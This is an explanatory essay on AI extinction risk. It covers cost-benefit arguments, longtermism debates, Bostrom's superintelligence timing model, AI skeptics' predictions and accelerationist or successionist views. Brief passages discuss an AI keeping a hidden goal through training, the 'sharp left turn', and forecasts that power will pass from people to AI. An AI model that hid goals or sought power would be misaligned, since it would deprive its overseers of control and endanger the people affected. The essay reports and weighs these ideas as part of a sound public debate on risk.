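Most people give future people a weight somewhere between 0 and 1, since they care about their grandchildren's generation but don't see 10^52 digital lives as a reason to do anything. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* says that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". The two sides seldom disagree mostly about values, as we would expect them to if their dispute depended on how much future people matter.

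### A cost-benefit calculation

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving lives, and it gives almost no weight to the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

The method starts with how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The department adjusts its figure for inflation and incomes, so using a more recent one would increase the benefits calculated below.

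Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Fewer than nine billion people are alive, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. A program that cuts the risk of catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that would save an expected 181,500 lives.

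At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. But the benefits come later than the costs, so the method discounts them. Using 7% a year, the highest rate that US agencies are told to use, and assuming that all the benefits arrive at the end of the decade leaves $646 billion. Shulman and Thornley project that their whole list of measures, from better vaccines to AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion. The benefits still exceed that cost, at about $517 billion, when the two count only the years of life gained by Americans already born.

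The AI part of the list is much cheaper. They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. Repeating the calculation with smaller and larger cuts in risk shows where it fails:

| Cut in the decade's risk | American lives saved on average | Discounted value | Worth $400 billion? | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 907,500 | $3.2 trillion | Yes | Yes |
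| 0.1 points | 181,500 | $646 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 points | 18,150 | $65 billion | No | Yes |
| 0.001 points | 1,815 | $6.5 billion | No | No |

The $400 billion program breaks even if it cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by about one in 1,600, and the $10 billion program if it cuts it by about one in 65,000. A program can't remove more risk than exists, so if the chance of a catastrophe this decade is one in a million, even the $10 billion program would cost more than it is worth if it worked perfectly, unless it had other benefits. A skeptic who thinks the risk is that low can reject the spending without taking a position on longtermism.

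The philosopher Toby Ord, however, puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a decade, and the $10 billion would have to reduce the risk per decade by only about one part in 700.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar, and their own best guess is 0.5, but they admit they don't have room for a full defense. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust such probabilities, would presumably reject this one too.

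A critic could also point out that Shulman was an adviser to the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They say openly that longtermists should promote this kind of policy because democracies would accept it. This is a good reason to check the inputs to their calculation, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### Alexander's advice and a reply to it

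Scott Alexander had made the same point less formally in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He complained that effective altruists were introducing AI risk by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000, and he preferred to tell people that "you and everyone you know might die". He cited a forecast that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. He thought longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree in practice, since both expect most of the danger before 2100.

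Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was suspicious of the claim that people should work on AI risk whether or not they care about future generations, and thought that perhaps nobody had checked it. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) tests the claim by estimating what it costs to save one present life in various ways.

For AI, he used an estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1% of its current level, and assumed 30 years of spending. With Ord's 10% risk and eight billion people, that $3 billion would save eight million lives on average, or one for every $375. Preventing engineered pandemics came to about $1,000 per life saved, and charities that hand out things like malaria nets came to about $4,500.

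On these figures, AI risk work looks twelve times better than malaria nets, but Lifland thought many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so someone who ignores future people might reasonably choose the nets. Commenters added reasons to lower the AI estimate. One, who wrote for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expected the first billion dollars to do 10 to 100 times as much good as later donations. Another noted that the 10% covers a whole century, during which many people alive today will die of other causes.

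Alexander answered that ordinary people wouldn't calculate if offered a choice between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. He noted that effective altruists were spending more on global health than on AI risk and animal welfare combined. But he also admitted that, to the extent he was a longtermist, it was because he felt extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that the original post had left this out, which felt somewhat dishonest when recruiting people to work on the problem.

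Lifland argues that reducing AI risk may not clearly rank above every other cause unless future people count. By his own figures, it is still a good cause on present lives alone, so a critic who quoted his title as an admission that concern about AI depends on future people would be misreading him.

### Where future people change the answer

Counting future people matters most to the case for reducing extinction risk when the reduction is tiny. A one-in-a-million cut saves about 8,000 of the people alive today on average. If humanity would otherwise have a trillion descendants, a number chosen only for illustration, it also saves a million of them. If the cut costs $10 billion, that comes to $1.25 million per life counting only people alive today, or about $10,000 counting descendants too. Malaria nets save lives for less than either amount, but with Bostrom's figure of 10^52 descendants,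 cutting extinction risk would be far cheaper per life than nets.

Counting future people also changes how extinction compares with a disaster that leaves survivors. If only present lives count, a 2% chance of a war that kills five billion people is worse than a 1% chance of an AI disaster that kills all eight billion, with 100 million expected deaths against 80 million. For a longtermist, the AI disaster is far worse, because survivors of the war could rebuild. Crary's complaint applies fairly well to this longtermist ranking, but someone can worry about both dangers without accepting the ranking.

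Some projects make sense only on longtermist grounds. Shulman and Thornley mention self-sufficient colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would be permanently cut off and trained to rebuild civilization. These would save hardly anyone alive today, but a government that regarded the loss of future generations as overwhelming might cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley say this longtermist argument "overshoots", and that voters would not accept such policies.

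### Is it Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Critics see the same trick in arguments about AI risk, where a huge imaginary benefit makes up for a negligible probability. Bostrom's argument about reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is open to this objection.

The usual reply is that most people worried about AI extinction don't think the probability is negligible. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, on his blog Cold Takes, that he believes the risks are "really, really big" and would think them worth working on even if he counted far fewer people as affected. He would be less convinced if the risks were very small, whereas Pascal's argument works for any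 probability above zero.

This reply is incomplete, because one donor can make only a tiny difference even to a 10% risk. Similarly, a day's work by an average safety researcher changes the odds by less than one in a million. Alexander wrote that nobody was really asking for $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001% less likely, because that much money could probably reduce the risk by more. Lifland was less sure, pointing out that this is the same price as $3 billion for 0.01%, which is only three times the upper limit that one proposed fund had set itself.

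Pascal's wager needs a payoff so large that the probability stops mattering, so the case for reducing AI extinction risk is not a Pascal's wager if it counts only people now alive. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 8,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $30 million, that is $3,750 per life, slightly less than Lifland's figure for malaria nets. Safety regulators routinely deal with small probabilities and large populations. This reasoning doesn't show that 10% is the right number, and a skeptic who thinks it is a guess has a better objection than Pascal's wager, because it addresses the evidence.

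### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher William MacAskill, who did much to popularize longtermism, replied to Alexander with a different worry. He feared that people who cared only about the present generation would hear how powerful AI might become, decide that its potential benefits to them were worth the risk, and become accelerationists.

Bostrom (2026) gives an example of that reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he sets future generations aside and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence. He says that building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

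His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, and if it made life neither longer nor better, no risk would be worth taking.

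People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. But with 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by about five percentage points, twice the chance of dying during that year. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is then 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the two effects nearly cancel and the best delay is about eight months. At 5%, it is best to launch at once.

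In the 50% case, the wait ends when the risk is still about 19%. A longtermist, who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future, would wait longer, because they would replace the 2.5% with the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, by the same reasoning they would wait about 38 years, until the AI risk is below 1%. On these numbers longtermism is the more cautious view, which counts against the claim that accelerationists and people who fear extinction share one ideology.

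Leaving future people out of the calculation doesn't always favor a faster launch, however. Bostrom's first model values a year of life in the 2900s as much as next year. If people discount later years at 3%, the highest risk worth taking in an immediate launch falls from 97% to about 44%. At 7%, the rate in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, it falls to about 26%. With a 50% risk and no prospect of making the system safer, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately if later years aren't discounted, and never to launch if they are discounted at 3%. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, the best choice at 3% is again to launch immediately.

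Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy, though a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk" makes it easy to report that he considers a 97% chance of extinction acceptable. When readers objected to the ethics, he answered that he would not argue that this is the correct stance, only that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He tentatively advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then being ready to pause briefly before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system.

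One of those readers observed that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another said that the calculation leaves out what ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children. Bostrom does discuss families, but he thinks the effects roughly cancel, because some people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and others want an earlier one for their parents'. He doesn't model the wish that the world not end, which many people have without being longtermists.

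The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead*. He calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and reads Bostrom as arguing for it. Häggström, who is 58, also worries there that an AI catastrophe might kill him before he turns 65.

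## What AI risk skeptics have written about AI progress

Some prominent AI risk skeptics predicted that current methods would soon stall, and they were wrong. Others never predicted this, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject it. People who expect fast progress often assume that skeptics deny it, and that they dismiss language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, as "stochastic parrots" that recombine their training text and will never get much further.

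### The paper that coined the phrase

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models were getting too big. They described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about which forms go together (hence "stochastic", or governed by chance) and without reference to meaning.

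They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meanings, because a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and text contains only the forms. If the model's output seems coherent, they say, that is because readers automatically imagine someone with beliefs and intentions behind any text.

The paper acknowledges that models were improving. It reports "striking gains" on tests of language understanding and says the models "bulldozed" existing tests. Bender and colleagues doubted that beating the tests in this way brought anyone closer to a machine that understands language. The paper's nearest thing to a forecast about capability is a footnote saying that automatic captions "likely may never be good enough" to replace human ones, which is too hedged to be judged right or wrong.

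Most of the paper is about costs and harms. The training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and two thirds of American Reddit users were men. The developers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which probably excluded many pages by gay and transgender people. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Fluent translations make errors like this harder to notice, so this part of the argument gets stronger as models write better.

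The claim about meaning has held up less well. According to the paper, nothing a language model writes is grounded in "any model of the world". A year later, in *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, but it developed an internal record of which pieces were where, and when the researchers altered that record, its moves changed to match. The result shows that training on symbols alone can produce a model of what the symbols describe, though Othello is a very simple world and the experiment doesn't show that chatbots understand English.

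When the paper came out, UW News, the University of Washington's news service, presented it as a warning about racism and environmental damage. It was already famous by then because Gebru had lost her job at Google after refusing to take her name off it, nine days before the conference accepted it, as Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* recounts. (Google said she had resigned.) In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The American Dialect Society later voted "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023. The phrase came from a paper about the harms of language models, but it had become shorthand for the opinion that they aren't really intelligent, and people began applying it to skeptics who had never used it.

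### Doubts about understanding, methods and speed

Skeptics who sound alike can doubt different things. Bender doubts that language models understand anything, and she could still say a system understood nothing if it proved a famous theorem. But the case for AI risk doesn't require understanding in her sense, or consciousness, so people concerned about that risk don't need to refute her.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun doubt that current methods are enough to produce human-level intelligence, though neither thinks it is impossible. Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are unreliable on their own and that researchers should combine them with older techniques for manipulating symbols. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. Doubting current methods doesn't have to mean dismissing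 the danger, and Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Melanie Mitchell is harder to classify. She has argued that success at a narrow task is not necessarily a step toward general intelligence, and she tests whether models get right answers for the right reasons. In a 2024 experiment, she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models simple letter puzzles (if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?), then repeated them with a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the models did much worse. This is evidence about the models they tested, and Mitchell didn't present it as a forecast about later ones.

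Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing but think the effects on society will come slowly.

### AI as normal technology

In their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and advise on how to treat it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", divide AI progress into four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as code editors. People then start to use the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits change to take advantage of them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so very fast progress in the first doesn't guarantee fast progress in the others.

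One obstacle is what they call the capability-reliability gap. A model may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough to be left to do it alone. In a December 2024 post, they ask readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. The problem gets worse for long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time.

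AI can be slow to become reliable when its mistakes do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but they took over two decades because nobody could let them crash millions of times. Hospitals have had similar trouble with a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

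Organizations are also slow to adapt to new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because the big gains came only when owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

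Skeptics also distrust benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they argue that the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving. It is a poor measure of the ability to prepare a case, which has no single right answer to grade.

Their argument about extinction distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people let it do through access to money, machines or the internet. They accept that capabilities are "likely to increase indefinitely", but they think people can still limit how much power AI systems get. Their disagreement is about control, and treating it as a denial of progress would be a serious misreading.

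### What "normal" does not mean

Several misreadings come from the word "normal". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the word doesn't mean "nothing to see here, move along". The guide says to expect large social effects from AI that nobody can predict, and gives the example of "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots reinforce people's delusions.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will come slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so they don't mean that progress will stall, either. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. By their reasoning, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect how many people agree with them.

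The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that slow adoption won't protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change before causing harm. It calls for governments to prepare by, for example, screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their software.

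The title "AI as Normal Technology" is partly responsible for the misreadings. The guide admits that "AI as Technology" would have been more accurate, though it wouldn't have signaled what the authors were arguing against. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets their view as allowing for a gradual path to systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and reasonably objects that "normal" is the wrong word for that. The legal journal Jotwell was more forgiving and predicted "constructive misinterpretation".

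It is also hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. If neither a breakthrough nor a disappointment counts against their view, critics may suspect that nothing does. The two do name one development that would make them more likely to be wrong, AI that can repeatedly improve itself, and they have made a few predictions that others can check.

### How the concerned have described skeptics

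Yampolskiy collected insults against people worried about AI and also sorted the skeptics into types: people who are not AI experts, experts in the wrong part of AI, professional skeptics, people with conflicts of interest, and people who have met only weak versions of the argument. He says many commentators "seem to be completely unaware" of the literature. He compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change and likens the industry to tobacco companies. He also says that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk, but supports this only with a link to one web page.

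The charge of ignorance is partly fair, since most AI experts don't recognize the term "instrumental convergence", according to the survey cited in the coffee robot discussion. But the charge is unfair to LeCun, who restated the argument correctly before rejecting it.

The comparison with evolution is much weaker. Biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution, whereas Yampolskiy grants that the evidence about superintelligent AI is not as strong, because no such system exists to test. He therefore calls doubts about AI risk skepticism rather than denial. He also discounts the opinions of people outside AI safety, including most AI researchers. That leaves mainly people who chose the field because they thought the danger was real, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among biologists. He does call skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings".

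His list of objections is useful evidence about what skeptics believe. Only about seven of its roughly 35 entries dispute how far or how fast AI can advance. The others include claims that people can turn AI off, that it can be just a tool, and that other problems are more important. Someone who believes these claims can still expect rapid progress.

Some later descriptions are more casual. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that language models used to be oddly bad at math and that "People used to gloat about that," as some people did. *AI is not normal technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to sharing that wish. The wish may explain why Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

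### What AI could do in 2026

The research organization METR measures AI progress with "time horizons". As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long tasks take human experts. They then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with task length, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour. METR updated its test early in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and the new estimates showed much faster progress. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, takes up a large share of computing budgets.

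The METR graph mostly covers software tasks with checkable answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people treat the results as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most products, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reliability. Neither objection gives any reason to think progress has stalled.

Mathematics has changed even more. In mid-2024, AI systems still struggled with high school math, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the "unit distance" conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) says the announcement "shook the mathematical world". That summer OpenAI solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison's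 *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) puts the cost at under $2,000 a problem, but notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped solve that year, and said the value of the rest was hard to measure. It still concluded that AI had probably sped up mathematical discovery. In some areas, the number of papers researchers posted online had doubled in less than a year.

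### How the skeptics' predictions turned out

LeCun's best-known prediction failed quickly. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could easily answer such questions. He may still be right that text alone isn't enough for human-level intelligence.

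Marcus made more precise predictions in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Willison notes that OpenAI published its ten proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and according to Zvi the model did the conversion itself. These were the model's own proofs rather than arbitrary ones from the literature, so they don't quite meet Marcus's standard, but AI looks likely to meet it before 2029.

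Another item required AI to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert. Google said in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and several colleagues pointed out in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Google met Marcus's standard. A third item, cooking competently in any kitchen, still seems beyond current robots.

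Marcus's broader claim, that deep learning was hitting a wall, was wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of progress sped up around the time "reasoning" models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Marcus has replied that systems that write code and use other symbolic tools are the sort of hybrid he recommended. That is a fair point about how the progress happened, but readers of his 2022 essay would not have expected so much of it so soon.

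Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter had a mixed record in predicting the benefits of longer reasoning. Its December 2024 post expected rapid short-term progress and said that longer reasoning would help most with problems that have clear right answers, such as coding and math. That was a good forecast, but the post also doubted that there were real-world problems where generating millions of words would help. The newsletter's own account of Google's operating-system run, which used 2.6 billion tokens (short pieces of text), calls the run part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods.

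Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, which the AI 2027 team misread, is harder to score. They think skilled teams with simple software can already get close to the limit of what anyone can predict, whereas in chess, fast calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. The prediction will have failed if AI systems do much better than the best human teams on the same questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit they haven't settled how much allowance to make for minor human faults, such as stating probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and they point out that people in one study's tests of persuasion stood to lose very little, such as a £20 bonus.

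These skeptics mainly predict that AI's economic effects will take decades. The mathematics results don't count against that prediction, because they are about AI's capability. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, by May 2026 even Derek Thompson, a writer who thinks AI's dangers call for extraordinary measures, agreed that growth and unemployment looked normal. But a year or two of normal growth and unemployment can't confirm a prediction about decades.

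These failures matter most for skeptics who dismissed extinction because they thought capable AI was far off, since they have lost much of their reason for doing so. LeCun's other reasons, such as the safeguards he expects engineers to build, don't depend on slow progress, so they are no weaker than before. The same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control.

### A failed prediction by the concerned

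In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate". His predictions about society were not, and he later conceded in a discussion with one of the two writers that they had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. For example, he expected AI propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into rival ideological territories.

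He predicted the technology better than LeCun or Marcus did, which is a good reason to take his forecasts of AI capabilities seriously. His record is much weaker support for the parts of *AI 2027* that depend on how governments, companies and the public respond, because he got that kind of prediction wrong.

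## What AI optimists and accelerationists have written about human extinction

Some people who expect very capable AI soon want it even sooner, and their opponents often accuse them of not caring whether humanity survives. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) reports that many of the industry's most influential leaders have predicted that machines will replace humanity as we know it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Gary Marcus, who reacted to a post by Elon Musk by saying that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines".

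The charge is true of some people, including a Turing Award winner. But it doesn't fit the best-known argument for faster AI, which is that delay causes human deaths.

### The cost of delay

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

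1. Many people die of things that more intelligence could prevent. He mentions car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.
2. AI adds to the intelligence available for solving these problems.
3. If AI arrives later, so do the solutions, and people die in the meantime.
4. Whoever caused the delay is responsible for those deaths.

The argument also assumes that faster AI won't kill more people than it saves, a premise Andreessen doesn't defend in the manifesto. Fortune (2023) asked about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end" and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The pause letter of March 2023 covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have left most specialized medical software alone. Andreessen could reply, however, that the most general systems may prove the most useful to medicine.

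A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing premise. About 62 million people die every year. Suppose that getting AI a year later costs a tenth of those lives, or 6.2 million. With eight billion people alive, the delay still saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Someone who thinks a delay would lower it by less than that can favor speed simply because they want people to live. (Bostrom's timing model tolerates much more risk because it counts the extra years people might live.)

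The rest of the manifesto is emphatically in favor of people. Andreessen calls them "the ultimate resource", thinks the planet could hold 50 billion or more, and lists depopulation among his enemies. He writes that "all the machines work for us". These passages are hard to read as indifference to whether humanity survives.

His treatment of the risk is much easier to fault. He lists "existential risk" next to "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology. A few months earlier, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he dismissed the danger, arguing that AI is code that people own and control, with no motives of its own. That is a poor answer to the coffee robot example, because the robot has no motives either, apart from the task someone gave it.

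Critics also point to the manifesto's closing list of "patron saints", which includes Nick Land, a philosopher who wrote in the 1990s about machine intelligence leaving humanity behind, and "Beff Jezos", a founder of effective accelerationism. But the list is weak evidence that Andreessen agrees with Land about humanity, because it also includes John Galt, a character in a novel, and Bertrand Russell, a socialist, even though Andreessen counts socialism among his enemies.

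### Optimists who give reasons for expecting survival

*AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, supplies some of what Andreessen left out. They compare controlling an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see inside or edit a child's brain, so they have to rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up to be decent people. Developers can inspect every number inside an AI system, and training changes those numbers directly. Developers can also run an experiment on the same system thousands of times. Belrose and Pope conclude that AI should be easier to control than people, and expect control to get easier.

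Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, replied to them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without their brain's learning process removing it, so an AI that learns in a similar way might keep one too. He also cited Pope and Belrose's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes thinks this estimate is much too low, but people who say a 1% risk deserves attention are not indifferent to extinction.

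Some people who worry about AI extinction risk have taken this sort of optimism seriously. Open Philanthropy gave Pope a $50,000 first prize for an essay arguing against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new areas but its good behavior doesn't. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, a profile of Pope, describes the prize and quotes him as one of a group who "do not think we are doomed from AI".

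Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is closer to the concerned than to Andreessen, and is a counterexample to the claim that accelerationists don't care about extinction. His 10,000-word essay *My techno-optimism* was a response to Andreessen's manifesto (Fortune, 2023). He agrees that most technologies leave people better off, that delay can do great harm, and that putting governments in control often ends in disaster. But he thinks a few technologies are exceptions, and that AI more capable than people is unusually likely to be one of them. He proposes "d/acc", which means accelerating technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, while avoiding concentrating power. The "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic".

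### Statements that can be read either way

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online in 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) present it as a "physics-first" philosophy. They think the laws of thermodynamics favor the growth of intelligent civilizations that capture more and more energy, and that people should help this process. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

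Critics quote this sentence most, and it has at least two meanings. It could mean that a mind made of silicon can matter as much as one made of cells, which many philosophers believe and which doesn't require anyone to die. Or it could mean that it makes no difference whether any biological people are left, as long as intelligence continues. The authors don't say which they mean. They say that only "parts of e/acc", Jezos among them, consider themselves post-humanists, so the sentence is a poor guide to what e/acc supporters as a whole think.

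In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Soon afterwards, he argued in an interview with Lex Fridman that markets would select for AI that is useful to people, since customers won't keep paying for a system that harms them. He therefore expects people to be around as customers, but in making this prediction about markets he doesn't retract the sentence about allegiance. Critics can reasonably quote that sentence as evidence of indifference, but calling it a wish for extinction overstates its meaning.

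In 2025, a New York Times columnist asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Torres (2025) recounts the exchange in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Thiel hesitated for so long that the interviewer remarked on it. Thiel then said that the question raised many implicit questions, and answered "Yes". He added that he wanted people to transform themselves far more radically than they do now. Many people have mentioned the hesitation but left out the answer. The full exchange suggests that he wants something to survive that he would call human but others might not.

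In the October 5, 2026 post that alarmed Marcus, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. Musk had used the same image as a warning in 2014, when he said he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. Musk doesn't say in the new post what happens to the humans afterwards, so Marcus was guessing when he wrote that Musk is ready to replace them. The guess had some basis, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main software is running.

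### People who would accept a successor

Other statements are much more explicit. Wright traces the view now called successionism back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1987 that machines would become something "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants".

Its most distinguished defender is Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning. In the abstract for a talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained why he thinks it is inevitable. He argued that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide on its behalf to stop. In his view, researchers will eventually work out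 how intelligence works, and they won't stop at the human level. He also expects the most intelligent things to gain resources and power over time, so he concludes that power will pass to AI or to people who have used AI to enhance themselves.

This part of the argument is a forecast, and people who dread the result can accept every step, as Patel did. They disagree with Sutton about how to feel about it. Sutton said that people can choose to see AIs as their "offspring" and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified. Patel answered that kinship isn't much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. He thought people should at least try to give AI good values, as they do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give, but he accepted that some outcomes would be bad and said that change should be "voluntary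 rather than imposed on people".

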